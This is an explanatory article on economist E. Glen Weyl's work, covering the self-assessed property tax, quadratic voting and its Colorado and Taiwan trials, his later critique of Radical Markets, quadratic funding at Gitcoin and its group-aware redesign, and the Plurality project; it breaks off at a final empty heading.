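# E. Glen Weyl's work from Radical Markets to plural technology

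## What Radical Markets proposed and what Weyl later rejected

E. Glen Weyl is an economist who designs rules for markets, voting and the funding of shared projects. He completed a doctorate in economics in 2008 and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a research group he founded at Microsoft, according to Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl*. He became widely known for *Radical Markets*, his 2018 book with Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Posner and Weyl trace inequality and political deadlock to concentrated private and public power, and they propose more competition as the remedy. Weyl attacked the book's central assumptions in a December 2020 essay but continued to support the experiments the book had inspired.

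The book applies mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people acting on their own preferences produce a good collective result. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and competition between the bidders helps reveal it. Ordinary markets tend to underfund public goods, such as street lamps, because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, trace the book's approach to the economist William Vickrey, who in 1961 looked for rules that would serve the general welfare without an all-knowing planner. Economists have since applied such ideas mostly in narrow settings, such as radio spectrum auctions, and Weyl wanted to return to Vickrey's broader aim.

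Posner and Weyl would let an individual citizen sponsor a migrant's visa and share in the gains. They would use antitrust law to stop large investors from holding big stakes in several competing companies. They would treat the data people supply to technology companies as labor, which the companies would have to pay for and people could bargain over collectively. Most of the book's theory concerns its other two proposals, a tax on property and a voting rule.

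### The tax on declared value

A private owner may refuse to sell her land to someone who would make better use of it, or ask far more than it is worth to her, and nobody else knows how much she really values it. Under the common ownership self-assessed tax (COST), an owner declares a price for a possession, pays tax on that amount, and must sell to anyone willing to pay that price. At a 5% rate, an owner who declares $1,000 pays $50 a year and must sell if anyone offers $1,000.

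If the thing is worth $1,000 to her, declaring $2,000 would keep most buyers away but double her tax to $100. Declaring $500 would save her $25 a year, but a stranger could then force her to sell it for $500.

The tax rate determines how close these two pressures bring her declared price to her true valuation. Adding a dollar to the declared price costs her five cents a year and earns her a dollar only if a buyer turns up. If the yearly chance of a buyer at her true valuation is also 5%, the gain and the cost cancel, and she does best to declare that valuation. She does better to declare a lower price if buyers are rarer than that, and a higher one if they are more common. Delivery vans and farmland attract buyers at different frequencies, so they need different tax rates.

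In a 2018 Philosophy Talk radio interview titled *Radical Markets*, Weyl put the tax rate at about 7% a year. He estimated that the tax would turn about two-thirds of the value of private property into common property, though the share would vary by type of asset. Everyone would receive an equal share of the revenue. He estimated that most families would receive about $24,000 a year and pay about $1,500 in tax, and that even a family that declared its property at ten times the current price to deter buyers would come out about $10,000 ahead.

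Debra Satz, the philosopher co-hosting the program, asked about people who do not want to sell because their children's school and their friends are nearby. Weyl answered that few Americans have such security now, since most rent or owe a mortgage, and that the dividend would help everyone afford stability. He also said he would rather start with radio spectrum, oil drilling rights and landing slots at Heathrow than with housing. That order is sensible, but in choosing it Weyl concedes part of his case. When a family moves away, its neighbors lose something too, and no price the family declares will cover their loss.

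### Votes at a squared price

Quadratic voting (QV) lets a person cast several votes on an issue, at a cost equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. QV addresses an old complaint about majority rule, that it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose three voters each gain 10 from a measure and a fourth loses 50. Majority rule passes it 3 to 1, and the group ends up 20 worse off. If everyone instead buys one vote for every 10 units they stand to gain or lose, the three supporters spend 1 credit each, the opponent spends 25, and the measure fails 5 to 3.

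Voters buy votes in proportion to their stake in the outcome because the price of each extra vote rises at a constant rate. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A voter keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her, which is her stake, *u*, multiplied by the chance, *p*, that the extra vote changes the result. Since the total cost is the square of the number of votes, *v*, a little more voting power costs her 2*v* per vote. She stops where 2*v* = *pu*, so if *p* is the same for everybody, a person with five times the stake buys five times the votes.

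Steven Lalley, a statistician at the University of Chicago, and Weyl proved that under this assumption about *p* only a quadratic price always gives the best collective decision. If the cost is proportional to the number of votes raised to the power *a*, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to their stake raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). If the cost is the cube of the number of votes, then, votes grow only with the square root of the stake. The opponent in the example would buy about 2.2 votes for each one that a supporter buys, and the harmful measure would pass, 3 to 2.2. As *a* rises further, the rule approaches one person, one vote, and as *a* falls towards 1, the voter with the largest stake buys so many more votes than anyone else that she decides alone.

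Lalley and Weyl (2014) drop the simplifying assumption of a shared *p* in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. Their model has two options and a large number *N* of voters, who each know only their own stake. The stakes are independent draws from a bounded distribution that everyone knows, and each voter maximizes her own benefit minus her own spending. A near-tie gives a blend of the two outcomes rather than a sudden switch. In every symmetric equilibrium, the expected loss compared with the best possible decision shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. Lalley and Weyl (2018) give the usual rate as 1/*N*.

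The proof is long because *p* is nearly equal for most voters but not for all. When opinion leans one way on average, an extreme voter on the losing side may have so much at stake that she would pay to overturn the result alone. The leading side therefore has to buy a margin large enough to deter almost all such voters. The probability that an "extremist" still finds it worthwhile is of order 1/*N*, so the damage shrinks as the electorate grows.

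In the early version that Posner describes in *quadratic voting*, voters pay in dollars, which favors the rich. Lalley and Weyl switched to credits that a community distributes fairly, and assumed that unspent credits keep their value for later decisions. In practice, organizers give voters a fixed budget for a single ballot with many items, the form that *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) examines. With a fixed budget, votes show what each voter cares about most, but not how much she cares compared with other people. For example, a voter with 100 credits who values two bills at 30 and 40 buys 6 and 8 votes, as does a voter with the same budget who values them at 3 and 4.

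Critics have questioned the theorem's conditions. A reference article, also called *Quadratic Voting*, reports that the election-law scholar Richard Hasen expects QV to fail because of collusion and unequal wealth, and that Goodman and Porter show formally that it yields the best policy only under restrictive conditions. Satz worried that the rule would reward fanatics. Weyl replied on Philosophy Talk that 100 credits on one issue buy only 10 votes, and that in a survey of 6,000 people only one had spent all their credits on a single issue. Lalley and Weyl also cite encouraging laboratory experiments in which participants bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes, with some noise. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advised against high-stakes political use without further trials on a smaller scale.

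### Colorado and Taiwan

The best-documented trial was in the Colorado House of Representatives in 2019. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had picked 15 bills, and the result was a set of near-ties that Chris Hansen, the chair of the appropriations committee, called "this big blob." A mutual friend put Hansen in touch with Weyl. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that the caucus gave its 41 members 100 tokens each to spread over 107 bills. An equal-pay measure, Senate Bill 85, came first by a wide margin, and nobody put all 100 tokens on one bill.

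Party leaders then adjusted the list, restoring some low-ranking bills they thought too important to drop, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two of the session's most significant proposals, referendums on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, had also drawn few votes. According to Hansen, members knew these would get money wherever they ranked, so they saved their tokens for other bills. The theory predicts this, because a voter gains nothing from a vote that cannot change the result, however much she cares about it. A low score in such a poll can therefore mean either that voters don't care about a proposal or that they are confident it will succeed without their votes.

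It is unclear whether QV chose better bills. Hansen told The Colorado Sun that it gave "a better signal with less noise", but also that many of the bills would have been funded under any procedure. Senate Democrats worried about computer glitches, so they ranked their favorites instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart in the Senate, considered ranking more straightforward. After reconciling the two lists, the Democrats funded more than 40 bills.

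Colorado legislators used quadratic voting more than once, which is some evidence in its favor. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, an account by RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl started to promote such ideas, describes polls by the Democrats of both chambers in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and by the Senate Republicans in 2022. These polls were anonymous and non-binding. State agencies also tried the method. A task force on behavioral health found strong support for one of 19 proposals, a new state agency, and the governor endorsed it. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results.

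Taiwan has used QV in the public vote of its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly government contest in which officials, data specialists and citizens propose ways of using public data to solve social problems. The organizers select five winning teams (Presidential Hackathon, 2026). Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, announced in PDIS's *"Quadratic Voting" and "Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax"* that the 2019 contest had adopted QV. In May 2020 the public vote drew 10,713 participants, of whom 9,536 voted, according to the Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票結果 公告*. There were 5,400 participants in 2022 (*2022總統盃黑客松 民眾平方投票結果*), 6,824 in 2023 (*2023民眾平方投票 公告*) and 7,267 in 2024 (*2024民眾平方投票*). The organizers used QV again in September 2026, giving each voter 99 points (*民眾票選操作說明手冊*, 2026). The 2020 and 2024 tallies list the votes and voters for each proposal, but not how much the public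 vote counted in choosing the winners.

### Weyl against the book

Weyl (2020), in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, argues that the theory behind the book assumes away the book's own subject, the value that people create together. Economists speak of increasing returns when a group, such as a city or a company, achieves more than its members could separately. QV is a way for such groups to make decisions, and the COST is a way to share what they produce. But the mathematics assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that each participant cares only about the outcome and how much money, or how many credits, she herself has left. In Lalley and Weyl's models, for example, a voter's payoff is the value of the result to her minus the square of her own votes, with no term for what anyone else gains or pays.

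That is a fair approximation when strangers divide up private goods, but it breaks down when people build things together and so also benefit from one another's resources. Weyl gives the example of four bidders for a work of art. Two are colleagues in the same New York office, the third is a local public gallery to which both donate, and the fourth is the government of a developing country that wants the work back. Either colleague is almost as happy if the other wins and hangs it in the office, and both would be glad to see the gallery get it cheaply. The government has no such ties to the other bidders, yet auction theory treats all four as equal rivals.

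QV also fails to account for ties between voters. One person who spends 16 credits on an issue gets 4 votes, while four allies who spend 4 credits each get 2 votes apiece, or 8 in total. The theory intends this extra weight for strangers with separate stakes, but members of one household or lobby would also get it by coordinating.

Voters who care about each other can do similar damage without colluding. If the three voters in the earlier example who gain 10 each are close friends, and each counts the others' gains as her own, each acts on a stake of 30 and buys 3 votes. The measure then passes 9 to 5, even though the gains, counted once, total 30 and the fourth voter loses 50.

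Weyl asks whether QV should pool the credits of romantic partners, co-workers or members of one religion before taking the square root. His answer is "somewhere in between", but a rule based only on individuals and their tokens cannot treat them that way. Weyl had changed his mind about collusion, meaning coordination among participants that gives them more influence than the rule is meant to allow. In 2018 Lalley and Weyl listed collusion among several departures from the ideal model and reported that these rarely reduced welfare under QV by more than a very small amount. By 2020 Weyl thought that much of what people label collusion is ordinary social life, which QV should support.

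The Taiwanese tallies fit the later view better. The 2024 winner of the public vote, a proposal on trust services for older people, took 15,082 votes from 1,742 people, nearly 8.7 each. The 99-point budget allows at most nine votes for one proposal, which use 81 points, so at least 1,146 of those supporters must have cast the maximum. In Weyl's survey, only one person in 6,000 spent everything on one issue. A contest entrant can rally an association or a workplace, but nobody organizes survey respondents. In 2020 the five proposals with the most supporters all concerned the sea or fishing, and each drew between 818 and 970 people who gave it about four votes on average. One community backing a slate would produce that pattern, since four votes on each of five proposals use 80 points. The totals cannot prove this because they do not link ballots to people. Neither the totals nor QV itself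 can distinguish an organized bloc from plain enthusiasm.

The essay also criticizes the rest of the book. Posner and Weyl imagined the COST as a tax on individuals, with the revenue going to individuals through something like a global state, but companies, nations and other collective bodies hold most wealth. Weyl now expects that several overlapping communities would own shares in a property and spend the income mainly on public goods. Individual visa sponsors would rely on matching and vetting services, and investors might capture the gains from migration after all. The antitrust chapter ignores the causes of market power, much of which comes from economies of scale. The book also missed what Weyl considers perhaps the best argument for data unions, which is that most data concern several people, so an individual can hardly own them.

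The economist Levine reviewed the book some months before Weyl's essay appeared and criticized it on different grounds. In *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl* (2020), Levine thought the plan against overlapping ownership was reasonably well worked out, but objected that most of the rest applies mechanisms built for narrow purposes to problems they do not suit. Levine thus objects to the misuse of standard theory, while Weyl objects to an assumption in the theory itself. A review from the Independent Institute is closer to Weyl's criticism, faulting the book for neglecting non-market institutions and the social setting that markets depend on. Posner did not co-sign Weyl's essay.

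Weyl still saw value in the proposals. In the April 2020 Conversations with Tyler episode *Glen Weyl on Fighting COVID-19 and the Role of the Academic Expert*, he called himself "a big fan of quadratic voting still" and said the question was what to use it for, suggesting that it could be used to ask the public which pandemic restrictions hurt most. He also criticized Milton Friedman for overlooking increasing returns, and he made the same criticism of his own book in the essay eight months later. There he still describes many of the book's ideas as fundamental advances and says he knows of no large-scale harm from using them. He wants people to keep trying them locally but fears that technocratic admirers will impose them from above. He also argues that statism and capitalism rely on the same mistaken picture of society even more than the book does. He thinks a better mechanism would need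 to take into account how participants are connected to one another as well as what each of them spends.

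## Quadratic funding and its redesign for groups

Weyl has since helped build a mechanism of that kind by revising quadratic funding (QF), a rule for paying for public goods that predates his 2020 essay. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), Vitalik Buterin (a founder of the blockchain Ethereum), Zoë Hitzig (then at Harvard) and Weyl proposed QF for a philanthropist or government that has money to give but doesn't know which projects deserve it. QV is of limited use to such a funder because somebody has to draw up the list of options before anyone votes. The three wanted people to be able to propose a new piece of free software or a local news site at any time, and to get it funded according to what it is worth to them.

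Ordinary donations and majority votes are both poor ways to fund projects that benefit a group. If a project benefits nine people equally, each weighs the full cost of giving another dollar against a ninth of the benefit, so the group gives far too little. A majority vote can make everyone pay, but it may reject a project that matters greatly to a few people. Many governments and employers match donations to encourage giving, and New York City matched small campaign contributions six to one. Buterin and colleagues considered the ratios and caps in such schemes largely arbitrary and looked for a rule that would set them.

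### The formula and its proof

Under QF, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If *n* people donate the amounts *c*₁ to *cₙ*, its funding is

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)²

Nine donors who give $1 each bring their project $81, of which the sponsor pays $72, while a single donor who gives $9 gets no match. The rule also discourages donors from splitting up. Ten $1 donors earn $100 for a joint project, but only $25 for each of two projects if they divide into groups of five.

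A short proof shows that QF funds projects at the right level. When one of the nine donors adds a cent to her dollar, the project's funding rises by about nine cents, so she pays about a ninth of the cost of the extra funding. If she is selfish, she keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a ninth of a dollar to her. The other eight do the same. At that point, another dollar of funding is worth nine ninths of a dollar, or $1, to the group, and any further funding would cost more than it is worth.

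Donors who give different amounts face different prices. Each donor's price is the square root of her contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions, √*cᵢ* / (√*c*₁ + … + √*cₙ*). These fractions add up to one, so the total benefit of the last dollar is again $1.

For example, two people might each get a benefit worth 10 ln *F* dollars from a project with funding *F*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar is worth 10/*F* to each person and 20/*F* to the pair, so the best level of funding is $20. Without a match, they stop giving when 10/*F* falls to 1, so the project gets $10. Under QF, each pays half the cost of extra funding and stops giving when 10/*F* falls to ½, so the project gets $20, with $5 from each donor and $10 from the sponsor.

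The result assumes that each donor cares only about her own benefit and her own money. It also counts a dollar the same whoever gives it, which takes for granted that wealth is fairly distributed. The value of one project must not depend on whether another gets funded, and each extra dollar must do less good than the one before. That last condition fails for a project like a bridge, which is worthless half-built, and for such projects Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people change or withdraw their pledges while the round is open. The organizers must also be able to tell whether two donations come from different people, and the donors must ignore the cost of the match.

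### Paying for the match

If taxes fund the match, donors have reason to consider its cost. Each citizen pays only a tiny part of any match, but together they pay all of it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if everyone considers this, funding stops when the next dollar is still worth about $2 to the public. The shortfall is mild compared with ordinary donations, where that figure grows with the number of people who benefit. Most of the shortfall comes from people who would pay to cut a project that raises their taxes and does nothing for them. If the rules forbid such negative donations and most projects serve a minority, funding is close to what it would be if donors ignored the tax cost.

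A philanthropist's money avoids the tax problem, but it can run out. For a limited budget, Buterin and colleagues give the quadratic formula a weight α between 0 and 1 and leave the rest of each donation unmatched:

*F* = α(√*c*₁ + … + √*cₙ*)² + (1 − α)(*c*₁ + … + *cₙ*)

With a weight α of 0.1, the nine donors' project gets 0.1 × $81 plus 0.9 × $9, or $16.20. Funding for a widely supported project now stops when the next dollar would still be worth about 1/α, here $10, to the people who benefit. Buterin and colleagues argue that the money is still well divided, because every such project falls short by about the same factor. In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), the economist Pasquini shows that the factor varies between projects. It varies more when the budget is small compared with what the full formula requires, and when some projects have many equal donors while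 others depend on a few large ones.

Matching also attracts fraud. With a weight α of 0.1, a person who poses as 20 donors and gives $1 under each name collects $40 from the quadratic part alone. Buterin and colleagues put the smallest profitable fraud at 1/α identities, here ten, but they leave out the unmatched part of the formula, which returns another 90 cents on each dollar. With both parts included, two names are enough, because the fraudster puts in $2 and gets back $2.20.

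Real people can do the same thing by agreeing to fund one another. Buterin and colleagues expected selfishness to limit this kind of collusion. In their example, 100 people give $1,000 each to a shared project and each receive about $10,000 from the proceeds. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 loses only about $200 of her share, so the cartel tends to fall apart. Pasquini points out that this protection weakens when the same people meet in round after round, because they can punish a cheat by withdrawing their support in the next round.

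Buterin and colleagues saw a paradox in quadratic funding because it is supposed to encourage communities but relies on donors not already having strong ties. They called their own discussion of collusion "thin" and asked for experiments.

### Gitcoin's popularity contest

The best-known experiment took place at Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and other public goods, mostly connected with Ethereum. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025), the organizers of each round vetted the projects, set aside a fixed matching pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and let people donate for a limited time. They then calculated each project's match with the QF formula and scaled all the matches down by the same factor to fit the pool. This amounts to the limited-budget version of QF, with the weight set after donations close.

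Pasquini studied two rounds from late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the matches reached the limit of the pool in less than four days, and by the end the total match under the formula was typically about 10 to 20 times the money available. Once a pool has reached its limit, increasing one project's match reduces the money left for others. Suppose two projects have nine $1 donors each and share a pool of $72, so each gets $36. If one recruits nine more $1 donors, its match rises to about $58 and the other's falls to about $14, even though the other has lost no donors.

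Pasquini also found that for every ten donations project team members made to other projects, at least two came back from the projects they had supported. This could mean that teams made deals with each other, or that developers like each other's work.

Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his co-authors interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that QF favored the most popular projects, and several of them called it a "popularity contest". Donors had little time to read dozens of descriptions, so they gave to names they recognized, and a team could gain more from advertising than from improving its software. One manager thought the problem partly corrected itself, because projects that promoted themselves heavily but delivered nothing lost support in later rounds.

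### When donors care about one another

Gitcoin had other tools for catching fake accounts, but most of this popularity was genuine, so Miller, Weyl and Erichsen set out to change the formula itself in *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022). In a summary published the next month, *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (2023), they argue that there is no mathematical difference between friends who naturally support the same things and conspirators who plan to. The optimality proof fails in both cases because it assumes that donors are isolated and selfish.

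In the 2025 paper, Miller, Weyl and Kanich assume that people give some weight to the benefits others receive, and prove that QF then pays a project more than the best amount, even if only one person cares about one other. In the two-person example, if each donor also counts half of the other's benefit, she acts as if the project were worth 15 ln *F* to her and gives until 15/*F* falls to ½. The project gets $30, but the best amount is still $20, because each person's benefit should count only once. With no match, the two would give until 15/*F* fell to 1. The project would get $15, and the net benefit would be about $1 higher than under QF.

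The theorem assumes a sponsor who pays every match in full. When the pool is fixed, as at Gitcoin, sympathy between donors mainly moves money from one project to another. Miller and colleagues compare a project that benefits two people with one that benefits only one person, by the same amount per person. As more of that one person's friends donate for her sake, her project receives a larger share of the pool, and with enough friends it receives nearly all of it.

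### Counting groups instead of people

Their remedy is connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), which gives a project a larger match when its donors come from different groups than when they come from the same group. In QF, each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their donations to the match, so four donors who give $1 each form six pairs and produce a match of $12. CO-QF applies the same calculation to pairs of groups.

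The organizers first decide which groups each donor belongs to and how strongly, using weights that add up to one for each person. For each pair of groups, the algorithm leaves out anyone who belongs to both. It multiplies each remaining donation to the project by the donor's weight in the group, then adds up the results for each group. It then multiplies the two totals together, takes the square root and adds twice the result to the project's match.

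If the four $1 donors each form a separate group, the match is $12, the same as under QF. If they form two pairs, each pair has given $2, and the match is twice the square root of 2 × 2, or $4. If all four are in one group, there is no other group to combine it with and the match is $0, so the project receives only the $4 they donated.

An earlier, stricter design took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had any tie to the other group. This guaranteed that a group's match would grow no faster than the square root of what its members gave, so giving four times as much would roughly double the match at most. In Gitcoin's data, the groups overlapped so much that the extra root often applied to every donation, and all the projects ended up with similar matches. Staff, round managers and grantees worried that good projects no longer stood out. Miller raised another problem in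 the forum discussion *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?* Revealing a new affiliation could reduce a donor's influence, so donors had a reason to hide their affiliations. The version Gitcoin adopted gives up the square-root guarantee.

Gitcoin also had to work out which donors belonged to the same group. It first looked at public records of event attendance and memberships on the Ethereum blockchain, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could have defeated that by each adding a small gift to a different project. Gitcoin finally treated every project as a group, with each donor belonging to the groups of the projects she supports, in proportion to the share of her donations that went to each.

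This choice has severe side effects. All of a project's donors belong to that project's own group, so when the algorithm compares that group with any other, the project has no donors outside it. A donation therefore counts only through the other projects the donor supports, and under the published algorithm a person who gives to a single project adds nothing to its match. If all of a project's donors support the same set of projects, the match is zero, whether they are colluding or are strangers who share good judgment. One of the eight round managers had noticed that people who independently saw the same teams deliver, and rewarded them for it, were losing influence.

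### How well it worked

Gitcoin introduced CO-QF in late 2023 and let round managers choose between it, plain QF and a blend of the two. According to Miller and colleagues, 32 of the next 38 rounds used CO-QF or a blend, and these gave away about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The 89% adoption rate in their abstract matches the share of the money, while the share of rounds is 84%. Some of this adoption may reflect habit more than preference, since the organizers of a 2025 round described CO-QF as Gitcoin's default in their *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*.

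All eight interviewees thought CO-QF distributed money better than QF, and five said it showed more clearly what would benefit their community. Four feared that it would reduce participation. Under QF, a donor could hope a $1 donation would bring a project $100, and teams campaigned hard for donations, which brought people to the platform. Two others expected CO-QF to help participation, because it gave donors and teams a reason to look beyond a single project.

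Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors, in five groups of five, deciding how much to give to one project. They varied how much the donors cared about one another and compared the total benefit under CO-QF and QF once no donor wanted to change her donation. CO-QF did at least as well in every case, even when the donors cared no more about their own group than about anyone else. But the simulated sponsor had unlimited money and only one project to fund, and each donor belonged to exactly one group. At Gitcoin, many projects competed for a fixed pool and the groups overlapped, so the simulations are weak evidence of how well its version worked.

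The designers evaluated their own mechanism, and one had worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing it. To limit bias, they interviewed eight volunteers, none of whom they had consulted before. They did not measure what the projects achieved with the money, so their evidence that CO-QF chose better projects is the opinion of these eight people.

### Gitcoin since 2025

Gitcoin has kept CO-QF but relies on it much less. Gitcoin (2026) describes its April 2025 round as the first to combine QF with another method, which was to pay projects for work they had already done. The organizers of one community round held alongside it based half of each match on CO-QF and half on an assessment of the project's impact. In October 2025 Gitcoin used six funding methods side by side. Of the roughly $1.8 million, $300,000 went into two QF pools run by Giveth, another donation platform, which used CO-QF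 to calculate the matches.

The choice of groups can affect how much matching money a project receives, as one result from those pools shows. In the discussion under *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a founder of the software project Recon asked why it ranked fifth in donations but only 28th in matching funds. The organizers answered that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified for a match, and that four of those nine came from people who had given to no other project.

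Gitcoin also reports that in one of the two pools, the money clustered around tools for analytics and visibility. Its reviewers concluded that QF alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. CO-QF can give less weight to donations from organized fans, but it cannot direct money to useful software that few donors have heard of.

Gitcoin has shrunk. Gitcoin DAO, the organization of token holders that governs the platform, dissolved its business unit, Grants Lab, in mid-2025. For 2026, it planned another grants round in the second quarter and set aside up to $500,000 for new ventures. Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, hoped to use the money to "do for 2026 what QF was in 2021". At the end of November 2026, the latest topics on Gitcoin's forum included a pilot called Love.fund, which pools people's commitments, but no new QF round.

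## RadicalxChange, Plurality and the research group at Microsoft

Weyl founded the nonprofit RadicalxChange Foundation in 2018, after *Radical Markets*, and soon began using it to correct the book. In December 2019, a year before his essay against the book, the summary of his talk *Radical Exchange 2.0* (2019) described assuming "an atomized individual identity" as a central mistake.

Weyl credits the change largely to fellow members of the foundation's board, including Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, and Audrey Tang. Allen had been writing since 2013 about the ideal of a "connected society", in which people form ties across social divides. Tang had been using the word "Plurality" since 2016 and, as Taiwan's digital minister, could show Weyl a government that was already trying such ideas.

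RadicalxChange now presents itself as the home of a movement for participatory governance in the age of AI. Its listed projects include an open-source voting tool, community currencies and a scheme, derived from the COST, for the partial common ownership of art. It also works with 500 Indonesian newsrooms that are bargaining collectively with AI companies, much as *Radical Markets* proposed that people bargain over their data.

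### Why Weyl calls himself a pluralist

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) defines pluralism as a social philosophy that supports the "flourishing of and cooperation between" different social and cultural groups. It has two parts, one about institutions and the other about knowledge.

An institutional pluralist thinks that groups matter in themselves, not only as tools for their members, and that no single group, such as the nation or humanity as a whole, takes priority over all the others. The US Senate is partly pluralist because it represents states, and so is Lebanon's constitution, which divides offices among religions. Weyl admits that many liberals he knows regard such arrangements as relics or worse. He also notes that the statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a chamber of industries that replaced parliament under Mussolini.

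Weyl's answer is to recognize more groups. American institutions protect small states, for example, but he wants them also to take account of religion, race and the split between city and countryside, which now divide the country most deeply. He also insists that groups be free to form and change, and that they answer to their members, which Mussolini's groups did not do.

The half about knowledge, which he calls epistemic pluralism, is the view that no single method of reasoning can find the best way to organize society. Economists start from scarce private goods and individual choice, while sociologists start from shared goods and groups. These premises conflict, yet both fields produce useful work. Attempts to merge fields usually create a new one, such as behavioral economics, without replacing the old ones. Weyl, once an Esperanto enthusiast, makes the same point about languages.

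He concludes from both halves that designers should give support from several different groups more weight than the same amount of support from one. One argument for this is statistical. Crowds often judge well because their members' errors cancel out, but people who share loyalties and sources of information tend to make the same errors.

Another argument concerns voting power. If 10,000 people vote independently, as if by tossing coins, most of their votes cancel and one side typically leads by about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together has about as much influence as all 10,000 independent voters. Lionel Penrose analyzed this in 1946 and concluded that a delegation's votes should grow with the square root of the population it represents. Real voters fall between these two extremes, so Weyl would discount their votes according to how closely they are connected.

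These arguments are strongest when people vote alike out of shared bias or coordination. But villagers may also vote alike because a planned dam would flood all their homes, and discounting their votes would then understate how much they have at stake.

### Identity built from relationships

A system can discount ties between people only if it knows about them. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), Puja Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin proposed a digital identity that would record such ties. A university, employer or club would issue a "soulbound" token to a person's blockchain account, and she could not sell the token or give it away. Her tokens would identify her by what she belongs to and who vouches for her, without a central register.

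If a user lost the key to her account, people from her communities could jointly restore it. In a vote, accounts with nearly identical ties would count for less than accounts with different ties, so a clique, or one person with many fake accounts, would gain less influence.

The book *Plurality* (2024), which Weyl and Tang wrote with many contributors, develops the same approach. Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, quotes its example of a person who wants to prove her age. Her school, her doctor and old friends already know it, so they can vouch for her without anyone watching her. If a few of them are corrupt, only the people who rely on them suffer. Weyl and Tang contrast this with biometric systems such as India's Aadhaar, whose administrators can link a person's activities across many areas of life.

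Buterin thinks the approach suits account recovery better than voting. A person who trusts the wrong friends to restore her account mostly harms herself, but a vote requires a whole community to agree on who its members are. Voters would also have the same reason to hide their ties that donors had under the early version of CO-QF. He predicts that if a voting system inferred ties from Twitter posts, people would write posts to appear as independent as possible, and might use bots to do so.

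### The Plural Technology Collaboratory

On his page *Special Projects Division*, Weyl calls the Collaboratory, his group at Microsoft, the world's largest research group in plural technology. In *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, Weyl, Jain and colleagues explain that they relaunched the group, previously called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory, because they expected models such as GPT-4 to make deception easier and more convincing. They wanted society's institutions to adapt as fast as the models improved. Their plans covered verifying content and identity, payment for people whose data train models, flexible educational credentials (a project of Allen's), public deliberation and decentralized computing. Allen's center at Harvard was one of the partners.

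The group's best-known output is the book *Plurality*. According to Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, Weyl wrote it publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and the contributors governed it with an open-source program called GitRules. They also used Plural Credits, a version of quadratic funding without money, to help record who had contributed what. The book was a small trial of the methods it describes, but the volunteers who took part already liked those methods.

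### What the book took from economics and from Taiwan

The book keeps quadratic voting and funding from Weyl's economics, but gives less weight to the votes and contributions of people who are closely connected. It also keeps a version of the COST in which several people or groups can each own part of an asset. Weyl and Tang still want markets, arguing that something has to coordinate people across the widest social distances and that a global market threatens diversity less than a global government would.

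Taiwan contributed ways of working with the public. Buterin writes that volunteers in g0v, a community of civic programmers, built improved copies of government websites, and ministries adopted the popular ones. Its volunteers also started vTaiwan, a process that used a program called Polis to consult the public on new laws.

In Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups participants by how they voted and highlights statements that every group supports. Finding and promoting these statements is known as bridging. Polis ranks statements by multiplying the shares of each group that agree. If 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another, a statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one has a 74% majority overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and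 ranks higher.

Taiwanese officials and citizens used Polis to help settle rules for ride-hailing services such as Uber. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) also credit Polis with finding compromises on marriage equality. They suggest that Taiwan's digital institutions partly explain why its young people ranked first in the world in a 2022 study of confidence in their own civic abilities. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because it cannot separate the effect of these tools from everything else that happened in Taiwan. The paper is also not an independent assessment, since Tang is one of its authors.

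Buterin's review of the book is friendly. He contributed a passage to the book, and Weyl and Tang discussed the review with him before he published it. He compares the book's ambition to reinventing liberalism, but sees it as a collection of ideas that people could accept or reject separately. For instance, someone may want voting rules to take social ties into account and still believe that great works come from a single author's vision.

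Buterin also found Plurality's goals modest. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10% and extend human life by two decades, while Buterin wants a future "10000x better than the present". He also noticed that the philosophy can support opposite conclusions, which suggests that it gives little guidance on the largest political questions. A pluralist could welcome billionaires because they add variety to a world of similar nation states, or welcome stronger states because they add variety to a world of similar billionaires. Buterin therefore recommends using Plurality alongside other ways of thinking about society, as a source of ideas for new mechanisms.

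### Team Mirai

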